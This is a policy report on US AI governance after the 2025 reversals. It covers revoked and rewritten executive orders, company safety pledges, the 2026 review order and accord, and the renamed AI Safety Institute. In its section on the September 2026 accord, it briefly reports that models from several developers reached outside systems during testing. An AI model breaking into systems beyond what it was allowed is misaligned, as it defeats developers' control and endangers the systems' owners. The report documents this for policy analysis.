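# Which AI governance measures survived the 2025 US policy reversals

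## What was in place by January 2025 and what the reversals changed

The United States has never had a comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. By January 2025 its AI policy consisted of company pledges, presidential instructions, agency rules, state statutes and understandings with other governments, most of them made in 2023 and 2024 under President Joe Biden. Much of this policy concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, revoked Biden's main AI order the same day, and three days later ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it.

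Some of the measures ended within months, while others continued under a new name or with a few paragraphs changed. Legal form explains part of the difference, because a president can cancel some kinds of measure alone but needs help to change or cancel others.

### The measures and their makers

The largest measure in place by January 2025 was Executive Order 14110, a presidential instruction to federal agencies that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing AI systems, the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, chemical and biological threats, and the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training the largest models (Federal Register, 2023).

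Several important measures did not depend on that order. The controls on selling AI chips to China predate it by a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, traces them to a rule of 7 October 2022, the first in a series (Federal Register, 2024). Companies made their first White House pledges three months before Biden signed the order, and state legislatures passed their own laws.

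| Date | Measure | Who made it | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, extended in 2023 and 2024 | Export controls on AI chips for China | BIS | Agency rules |
| July 2023 | Voluntary safety commitments | AI companies, at the White House's request | Pledge |
| October 2023 | Duty to report large training runs | President Biden, through the Commerce Department | Executive order |
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department | Departmental decision, with money from appropriations |
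| November 2023 | International scientific assessment of AI | Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain | International arrangement |
| March 2024 | Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Memorandum to agencies |
| May 2024 | State AI laws, beginning with Colorado's broad statute | State legislatures and governors | State statute |
| May 2024 | International network of AI safety institutes | Governments meeting in Seoul | International arrangement |
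| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule, on chip exports worldwide | BIS | Agency rule |

### Who can undo each kind of measure

A pledge is the easiest measure to undo, because the company that made it can stop honouring it without any official's agreement. A regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive advertising, but that falls well short of requiring the company to keep it. A new president cannot revoke a pledge, but a change of administration can affect whether anyone in government still asks about it.

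A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one, without the consent of Congress or the courts. Revocation does not by itself undo what agencies have already done under the order, a point that caused much confusion in 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that the revocation cancelled Biden's order but did not address the agency actions that had followed from it. A memorandum to agencies stands until its issuer replaces it. A body like the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up without a statute, continues until the department closes it or its funding ends.

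Agency rules bind people outside government, and removing one normally takes longer. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for the final text, and a court can set the result aside. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from most of these requirements, so BIS can put a chip rule into effect before taking comments, and can withdraw one just as quickly. An agency can also stop enforcing a rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI diffusion rule and said it would not enforce it. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*.

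Appropriations are permissions to spend, and Congress usually grants them for one year. Unlike most laws, they expire unless both chambers and the president agree to renew them. A president who wants to cancel money within the year needs Congress's approval under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

To repeal a federal statute, both chambers of Congress must pass a new one and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Statutes are therefore the hardest federal measures to undo, but many only *authorise* a measure, leaving officials to decide whether to act. Officials can then drop the measure without changing the statute. If a statute *requires* a measure, someone is obliged to act until a legislature changes the law.

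A president cannot repeal a state statute. The state's legislature and governor can repeal it, a federal court can strike it down, or Congress can override it with federal law (preemption). Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore relied on indirect pressure. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force to take up conflicts with federal policy, and a plan to tie broadband funding to states' AI rules.

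International arrangements in this field are political statements and working groups, not treaties. The president can withdraw the United States from one, but that does not end the arrangement, because the other members can keep meeting, publishing and paying for staff.

### The reversals of 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on AI, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it 59th among 78 revocations. The later order's opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, and gives no reason related to AI. The heads of the White House domestic and economic policy councils were to review all federal actions taken under the listed orders and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

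Trump revoked Biden's order without Congress, but he notified the Speaker of the House by letter on 17 March 2025 because the order had also amended an older declaration of emergency over malicious cyber activity. He wrote that the emergency remained in effect.

Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", followed on 23 January. It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told them to identify any action under the Biden order that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed, and until then to grant all exemptions the existing rules permitted.

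Executive Order 14179 told officials to sort through the Biden administration's AI measures and allowed them to revise measures as well as repeal them. Commentators often describe the order as more sweeping than this. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that it ordered officials to terminate all the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models. Trump's December 2025 order credits Executive Order 14179 with revoking Biden's AI order, but the revocation is in Executive Order 14148.

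The United States presented its new policy to other governments in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of government meetings that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. No existing measure lost legal force as a result, but partner governments learned that Washington no longer wanted safety at the centre of these meetings.

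The White House released *Winning the Race*, the action plan that Order 14179 had called for, on 23 July 2025. Officials expected to carry out its policies over the next six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Its call to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", which Klare quotes, drew the most attention. But the plan's first pillar also included building what Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* calls an AI evaluations ecosystem, so the government meant to keep supporting AI testing. The plan itself changes no law, and an agency or Congress must act on each item for it to take effect.

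Policy changed again with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which provides for developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The National Security Agency decides which models count. Klare links the change partly to the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and partly to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of its AI. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance (quoted in Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice. As of 13 October 2026, the administration had not published the framework that governs the scheme, so outsiders had little evidence for judging whether it is voluntary in practice.

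Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) gives them at least 54 Senate seats and, based on an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats. They take over in January 2027. Within two days of the vote, Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, was calling on them to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

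With those numbers, Democrats can block a law preempting state AI statutes and bargain over every appropriation. But ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Any new AI statute before 2029 therefore needs Republican votes and almost certainly Trump's signature.

### Four questions and four outcomes

A measure can stay on the books long after anyone has stopped applying it, and an office can keep its budget while doing a different job. Judging survival therefore takes four questions:

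- Is the measure still in legal force?
- Does it have staff and money?
- Does anyone use it?
- Does it serve its first purpose?

Each measure gets one of four labels based on these answers. A measure is *kept* if it passes on all four questions. It is *narrowed* if it has the same purpose but less reach, such as covering fewer companies or countries. It is *repurposed* if the same body or tool has a new aim, and *dropped* if it no longer operates. Because several measures changed in 2025 and again in 2026, each label applies only as of a given date.

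### A dropped measure: the duty to report training runs

The clearest case of a dropped measure is the reporting duty in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get the model to behave dangerously. The order defined these models as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

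Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order fixed these thresholds:

- for most models, more than $10^{26}$ computing operations in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, more than $10^{23}$ operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second in a single datacentre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

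Any cluster that had to be reported could, within a couple of months, train an ordinary model large enough to require reporting. A cluster running at exactly $10^{20}$ operations per second would perform $10^{26}$ operations in $10^{6}$ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training uses only part of a machine's theoretical speed, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks.

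The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that helps the government ensure industry can supply the national defence. BIS sent companies the first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, companies would tell BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they had under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions. A company that fell below the thresholds would keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

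The proposal raised the network threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that responding would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

Critics objected more to the order's legal basis than to the burden it imposed. The Mercatus Center argued that the order stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text and history, since disclosure has little to do with producing or stockpiling goods. BIS could point to the Act's wording, which lets the president require reports and gather information for studies of the industrial base. It also said the armed forces would need AI models that were reliable and hard to sabotage. BIS seems to have had the stronger argument on whether the Act allowed the government to request information.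 The objection is stronger against using a production statute to run an ongoing system of safety disclosure. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 removed the instruction behind the reporting duty. BIS had not made its rule final, and the proposal listed the order among its legal authorities. A proposed rule binds nobody, so companies had nothing left to comply with, whether or not BIS formally withdrew it. The duty fails all four questions, although the Defense Production Act, which authorised the reports but never required them, was unchanged.

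The 2026 order invites developers to submit a model before release, but it does not restore the 2023 duty to disclose training they were still planning. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, welcomed the order but told reporters he "would go farther", through a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

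### A rewritten measure: the rules for agencies' own use of AI

The rules on how federal agencies use AI came from the same executive order. Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) lists both the rules and the reporting duty among the order's instructions. OMB, the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, issued the main memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, and one on buying AI, M-24-18, later that year. Friedler (2026) traces the rules to years of civil society, academic and government work on the harm AI can do to civil rights, and regards them as concrete protections against that harm.

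Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise both memoranda "as necessary". The replacements came out slightly late, in April 2025, as M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They keep most of the earlier structure. Every agency still needs a chief AI officer, a post that at least 57 agencies had filled by July 2024. The council of those officers, the agency governance boards and the public inventories of AI uses also continue.

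The safeguards changed more in name than in content. Biden's memorandum had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, and the new one merges them as "high-impact AI". According to Brookings, agencies must still test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a meaningful chance of human intervention. The OMB text requires agencies to stop using any system whose risk they cannot adequately reduce. Agencies must now disclose any waivers they grant themselves.

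The new list of high-impact uses drops some earlier entries on election infrastructure and on copying a person's likeness without consent. The compliance deadline moved from 1 December 2024 to April 2026. The purchasing memorandum became stricter on one point, barring vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. It also urges agencies to buy American AI.

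On paper, these rules were narrowed a little but otherwise kept. OMB was still running the reporting system in 2026, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites M-25-21 as current policy. It is harder to tell how carefully agencies follow the safeguards. Brookings warned in May 2025 that the purchasing rules would bind contractors only once agencies wrote them into contracts.

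The contrast between the agency rules and the reporting duty has several possible explanations, and one pair of cases is not enough to separate them. One is statute. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires inventories, so OMB could not have abolished everything. Another is that the agency rules put the work on the government's own staff, while the reporting duty put it on private companies. The agency rules also had a Republican precedent in Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, and they could serve the new aim of adopting AI faster.

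### Three possible explanations

A wider set of cases can test three explanations of why some measures lasted.

If a basis in statute explains which measures survived, measures that a law requires should outlast those that a law merely authorises, and measures with no statute behind them should do worst. Two things would count against this explanation: officials abandoning a required measure, or companies continuing to keep a voluntary pledge.

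Some measures may have survived because they serve national security. An administration that wants to beat China and protect its own networks has reason to keep tools that help it do so, whichever administration created them. But almost any AI measure can be described as serving national security. BIS justified the reporting duty by the needs of the defence industry, and the duty still ended in January 2025. A fair test of this explanation has to consider what a measure does and which officials rely on it, as well as its preamble.

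*Acceptance by industry.* Companies can lobby against a measure, sue over it, ignore it, or defend it if it suits them. It is hard to say which companies count, because a chip seller and a model developer may want opposite things from the same rule. Companies may also tolerate a measure because it requires little of them, in which case their acceptance is more a sign that the measure is weak than an explanation of why it lasted.

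## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Companies kept publishing safety frameworks after Biden left office, even though their pledges were not legally binding and could easily have been among the first measures to lapse in 2025. By September 2026, the Trump White House was collecting pledges of its own. The newer pledges cover fewer subjects than the older ones, and fewer companies have signed them.

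### The White House pledges of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced pledges from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His officials promised that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow, according to AGORA's archived copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The order came three months later, but Congress never passed the legislation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight more signatories from September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and Apple from July 2024.

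The full text of the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) contains eight commitments. The first was to have company staff and outside experts red-team each major release, testing whether the model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it showed bias. Companies would also protect the weights of unreleased models by limiting access to staff who needed it and running a programme to detect insider threats.

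The companies also committed to joining a forum for sharing safety practices and warnings about new dangers, rewarding outsiders who found flaws, and publishing a report on each significant new model that covered its limitations and safety test results. They promised to develop ways of identifying AI-generated audio and images, research societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

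Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Wang and colleagues point out that for the September signatories, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. That brought in companies well behind the frontier.

The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. No such federal regulation exists, so by their own terms the pledges still apply. But nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and a company that broke a pledge faced no penalty. Apart from the model reports, companies did not have to publish anything about what they had done.

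### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Britain and South Korea announced a second set of pledges at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Nine had also signed the White House pledges, and the other seven were Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and Elon Musk's xAI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

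The Seoul signatories reaffirmed all eight White House commitments in nearly the same words. They then added something more concrete: each would publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it would handle severe risks, before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company would

- define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
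- assess how close its models were to those thresholds;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them;
- set out what it would do if a model reached one.

A company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all. The White House pledges had no such provision. However, each company set its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. A company could therefore avoid a pause by redefining the risk that would trigger one.

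The commitments made at the Seoul summit were not enforceable either. Four leading developers had already agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### Compliance up to the end of 2024

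Wang and colleagues did the most detailed check on the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on every one. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies could earn points only for evidence they had published themselves by 31 December 2024.

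The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst, with four, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Both groups had had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the pledges fitted the July group's business better.

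A score of 53% means that companies had documented about half of what they promised. They did not necessarily break the other half, since a company may protect its model weights well but prefer not to describe how. The scoring was also generous in places. Companies with no audio or image models automatically passed the watermarking indicators, which helped raise the watermarking average to 92%. A company could also earn a point for one constructive step even if its other actions undercut that step.

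Scores varied widely between commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as marketing. The average score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Security of model weights had the lowest average, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Its company-level details fit the lower figure. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and Amazon and Google can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

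Some of the compliance depended on the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed and redirected in 2025. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, and both earned it through testing agreements with the institute.

### After the government stopped asking

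The evidence in that study ends three weeks before Trump took office, so it provides only a baseline, though Wang and colleagues note that revoking Biden's order left the pledges untouched. The new administration seems to have ignored them. In March 2025, Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its transparency web page. After journalists asked about the removal, the company said it still stood by the commitments.

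The Seoul promise is easier to track because it produced documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. That is fewer than the 16 original signatories, and the list of signatories had grown by February 2025. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks against risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

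Those scores measure the quality of the plan, whereas the White House average of 53% measures how much of a promise the company had visibly carried out. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more damaging finding is that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

Several companies fell short of their promises or loosened them during 2025 and 2026:

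- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and defended the delay by calling the release experimental.
- OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.
- xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and produced one in August.
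- Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and gave up its promise to halt training, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards were not ready.

None of these four companies abandoned its framework outright, but OpenAI and Anthropic loosened the clauses that could have hurt them most, which might have held back a model while competitors went ahead. The change of administration does not fully explain this, because OpenAI's new clause concerns the behaviour of rivals, and competition would have pushed in the same direction under any president. The change did remove a White House that had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities.

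### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The federal government began asking AI companies for voluntary commitments again in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. In *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, the newsletter writer binarybreakaway (2026) traces Executive Order 14409 to that decision, as Klare does in part. The order does not mention Mythos, but its text is consistent with this explanation because it covers models only on the basis of their cyber capabilities.

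Trump abandoned a first draft of the executive order in May. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, that draft would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure:

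1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
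4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get access. The order sets no interval between their access and public release, so a developer could release the model publicly soon afterwards or months later. The threshold depends on a classified process, so outsiders cannot work out which models the order covers.

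The order is less clear about who does the testing. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of setting up the programme. NIST, which houses the government's civilian AI testers, has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Department. BGR reports that the May draft left Commerce out altogether. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not settle which organisations should carry out technical work such as building the tests. The order also provides no new money.

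A developer can refuse to take part, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. The order also doesn't let officials stop a release, whatever they find in the 30 days, and section 3(c) disclaims licensing and preclearance. The Congressional Research Service therefore warns of gaps if major developers stay out, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short to find the dangers.

But the disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises, and another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. The same briefing mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but doesn't explain the legal basis. If officials can do that by other means, a developer has good reason to accept an invitation to cooperate. This partly supports Conner's doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's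 AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) takes a middle position, calling the order voluntary in form while stressing how much machinery it creates.

Reporting was compulsory under Biden's policy, whereas Trump's order invites developers to submit a model that the NSA considers dangerous in one field. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore overstates the return when it describes the order as a full circle back to Biden's policy. The newer order does give the government access to the model itself, which Biden's reporting duty did not.

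The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but declined to describe its contents. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it on 10 September, and it had not done so by mid-October. Companies can read the 2023 and 2024 pledges and judge whether rivals are keeping them, but the public has no text against which to judge conduct under the 2026 framework.

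### The accord of 29 September 2026

In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such incidents at Anthropic alone. On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

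The accord consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in most detail:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
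2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards. The accord sets no deadline for building the layers and no penalty for a company that never builds them, and it assigns no government office to receive the audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by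 DNI Jay Clayton*). The group could follow up on the accord, but its creation did not in itself add any duties to it.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who had signed the accord, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

Most of the 2023 pledges have no counterpart in the accord:

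| White House pledge, 2023 | Closest term in the 2026 accord |
|---|---|
| Red-team models internally and externally, including for societal risks | Monitor capabilities and alignment; an outside evaluator assesses the controls. No mention of societal risks |
| Share information with companies and governments | Companies meet regularly to set standards. No promise to share information with government |
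| Protect unreleased model weights | None |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | None |
| Help users identify AI-generated sound and images | None |
| Publish reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | None. Auditors and internal teams report to the board committee |
| Research bias, privacy and other societal risks | None |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | None |

Even in the two partial matches, the companies promised to test models for specified dangers and publish the results in 2023, but only to have a system of controls and let someone examine it in 2026. An auditor could confirm that every control was working as intended without the public learning anything about the model. The accord also lacks the main promise made at Seoul, which was to hold back a model if the company cannot make it safe enough.

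The accord has stronger provisions for checking compliance than the 2023 pledges. Wang and colleagues identified the lack of any way to monitor compliance as the central flaw of those pledges, and the outside auditor and the board committee address part of that criticism. However, they recommended that the public be able to verify compliance, and under the accord only a company's own directors and a firm it chose as a partner learn whether it has kept its word. The accord also adds monitoring of models during training and a promise to stop them breaking into other systems. That promise plainly reflects the summer's incidents.

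### Cheap promises or drafts of later law

A sceptic would say that the pledges lasted because they required little of companies. Companies do best on commitments they would have met anyway, such as advertising what a model can do, and worst on securing weights and sharing information with government, which require them to spend money or give something away. OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their published frameworks when a clause might have slowed them down. A president who campaigned against AI regulation could sign the 2026 accord because it does not regulate anyone.

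The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Half of the 16 companies had no public evidence of paying outsiders to find flaws in their AI systems. Doing so costs a large technology company almost nothing, so inattention explains the failure better than expense does. The low score for model weight security may partly reflect secrecy. Nobody has measured what these companies would have done without the pledges, so the scores don't show which promises changed behaviour and which described what the companies were already doing.

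The opposing view is that voluntary pledges establish what a responsible company does, and legislators later make it compulsory. The Biden administration stated this intention in the text of the White House commitments. The Seoul signatories adopted the White House list almost unchanged and added safety frameworks, and California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish such frameworks. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks for federal rules. Trump and the six company leaders acknowledged in September 2026 that it might make sense to turn their steps into law.

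The state laws are the best evidence here, because they bind companies regardless of federal policy. A company's support for codifying its own pledges is weaker evidence, since a law that requires only what the company already does is the mildest regulation it could hope for. The two views can also be combined. Legislators can copy an undemanding promise with little resistance because companies already claim to keep it, but they may copy its vagueness too. Stelling and colleagues warn of this when they find that new laws rely on frameworks whose commitments are too vague to check. The pledges therefore seem to have shaped later law mostly by supplying its form, while each company still largely decided how much its own framework had to contain.

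### Whether the 2023 commitments survived

The 2023 commitments never had legal force, so the 2025 reversals did not change their legal status. No federal office ever had the staff or money to monitor them, though the companies' own safety teams did much of the work the commitments describe. Companies still test models before release and publish reports on them, but the White House no longer refers to the 2023 text when it asks companies to do more. The pledges were originally meant as a stopgap until federal regulation, which has not arrived.

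As of early October 2026, the 2023 commitments are best described as narrowed. Trump and the six companies did not cancel them, and the accord has the same broad purpose of having developers control the risks of their most capable models. But only six companies signed the accord, compared with 16 for the 2023 commitments, and it covers only parts of two of the eight subjects. In practice, the White House has replaced the 2023 commitments with a smaller set of the same kind. Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft did not sign the accord, so the promises they made to Biden still apply to them.

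## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The accord of September 2026 left companies to arrange their own audits, although the Commerce Department already had an office that tested frontier models for dangerous abilities. The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The office kept testing models through both name changes. But by November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials reportedly answered to the White House.

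### An office inside the standards agency

The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit, and put it inside NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards that companies mostly adopt voluntarily. NIST had extensive expertise in testing but little experience regulating companies. Congress passed no law creating the institute, so the department relied on NIST's general authority to do research and write standards. That authority allowed the department to open the institute but did not require a later secretary to keep it.

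The institute had an initial budget of $10 million, and Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a community reference page. More than 280 organisations joined a consortium to support the institute. The Commerce Department had given it three main jobs: standards for the safety and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study new and known risks. In 2024 the institute also drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse of their models.

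The institute had no power to demand access to a model, so it depended on agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, which let the institute examine major new models before and after release. The institute's staff would test the models, report their findings to the company and suggest improvements. The company would decide how to respond, and the institute could not delay a release.

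The US AI Safety Institute published its first result in November 2024, an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet conducted jointly with Britain's AI Safety Institute. The testers measured the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to defeat its safeguards.

The programme grew under Trump. By spring 2026 the Commerce Department's website also described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 analysis, reports that the department removed that section of the site in May without explanation. Two people familiar with CAISI's work nevertheless told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

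### The new name and mission of June 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of Trump's return. The press reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Federal probation usually lasts a year or two, and few people at such a young institute had served longer than that, so the cuts could have removed much of its staff. The institute stayed open through the spring, but it had no obvious place in the new administration's policy.

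Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute on 3 June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that officials had imposed censorship and regulation under "the guise of national security", but his announcement still centred the testing programme on national security. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the renamed office would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

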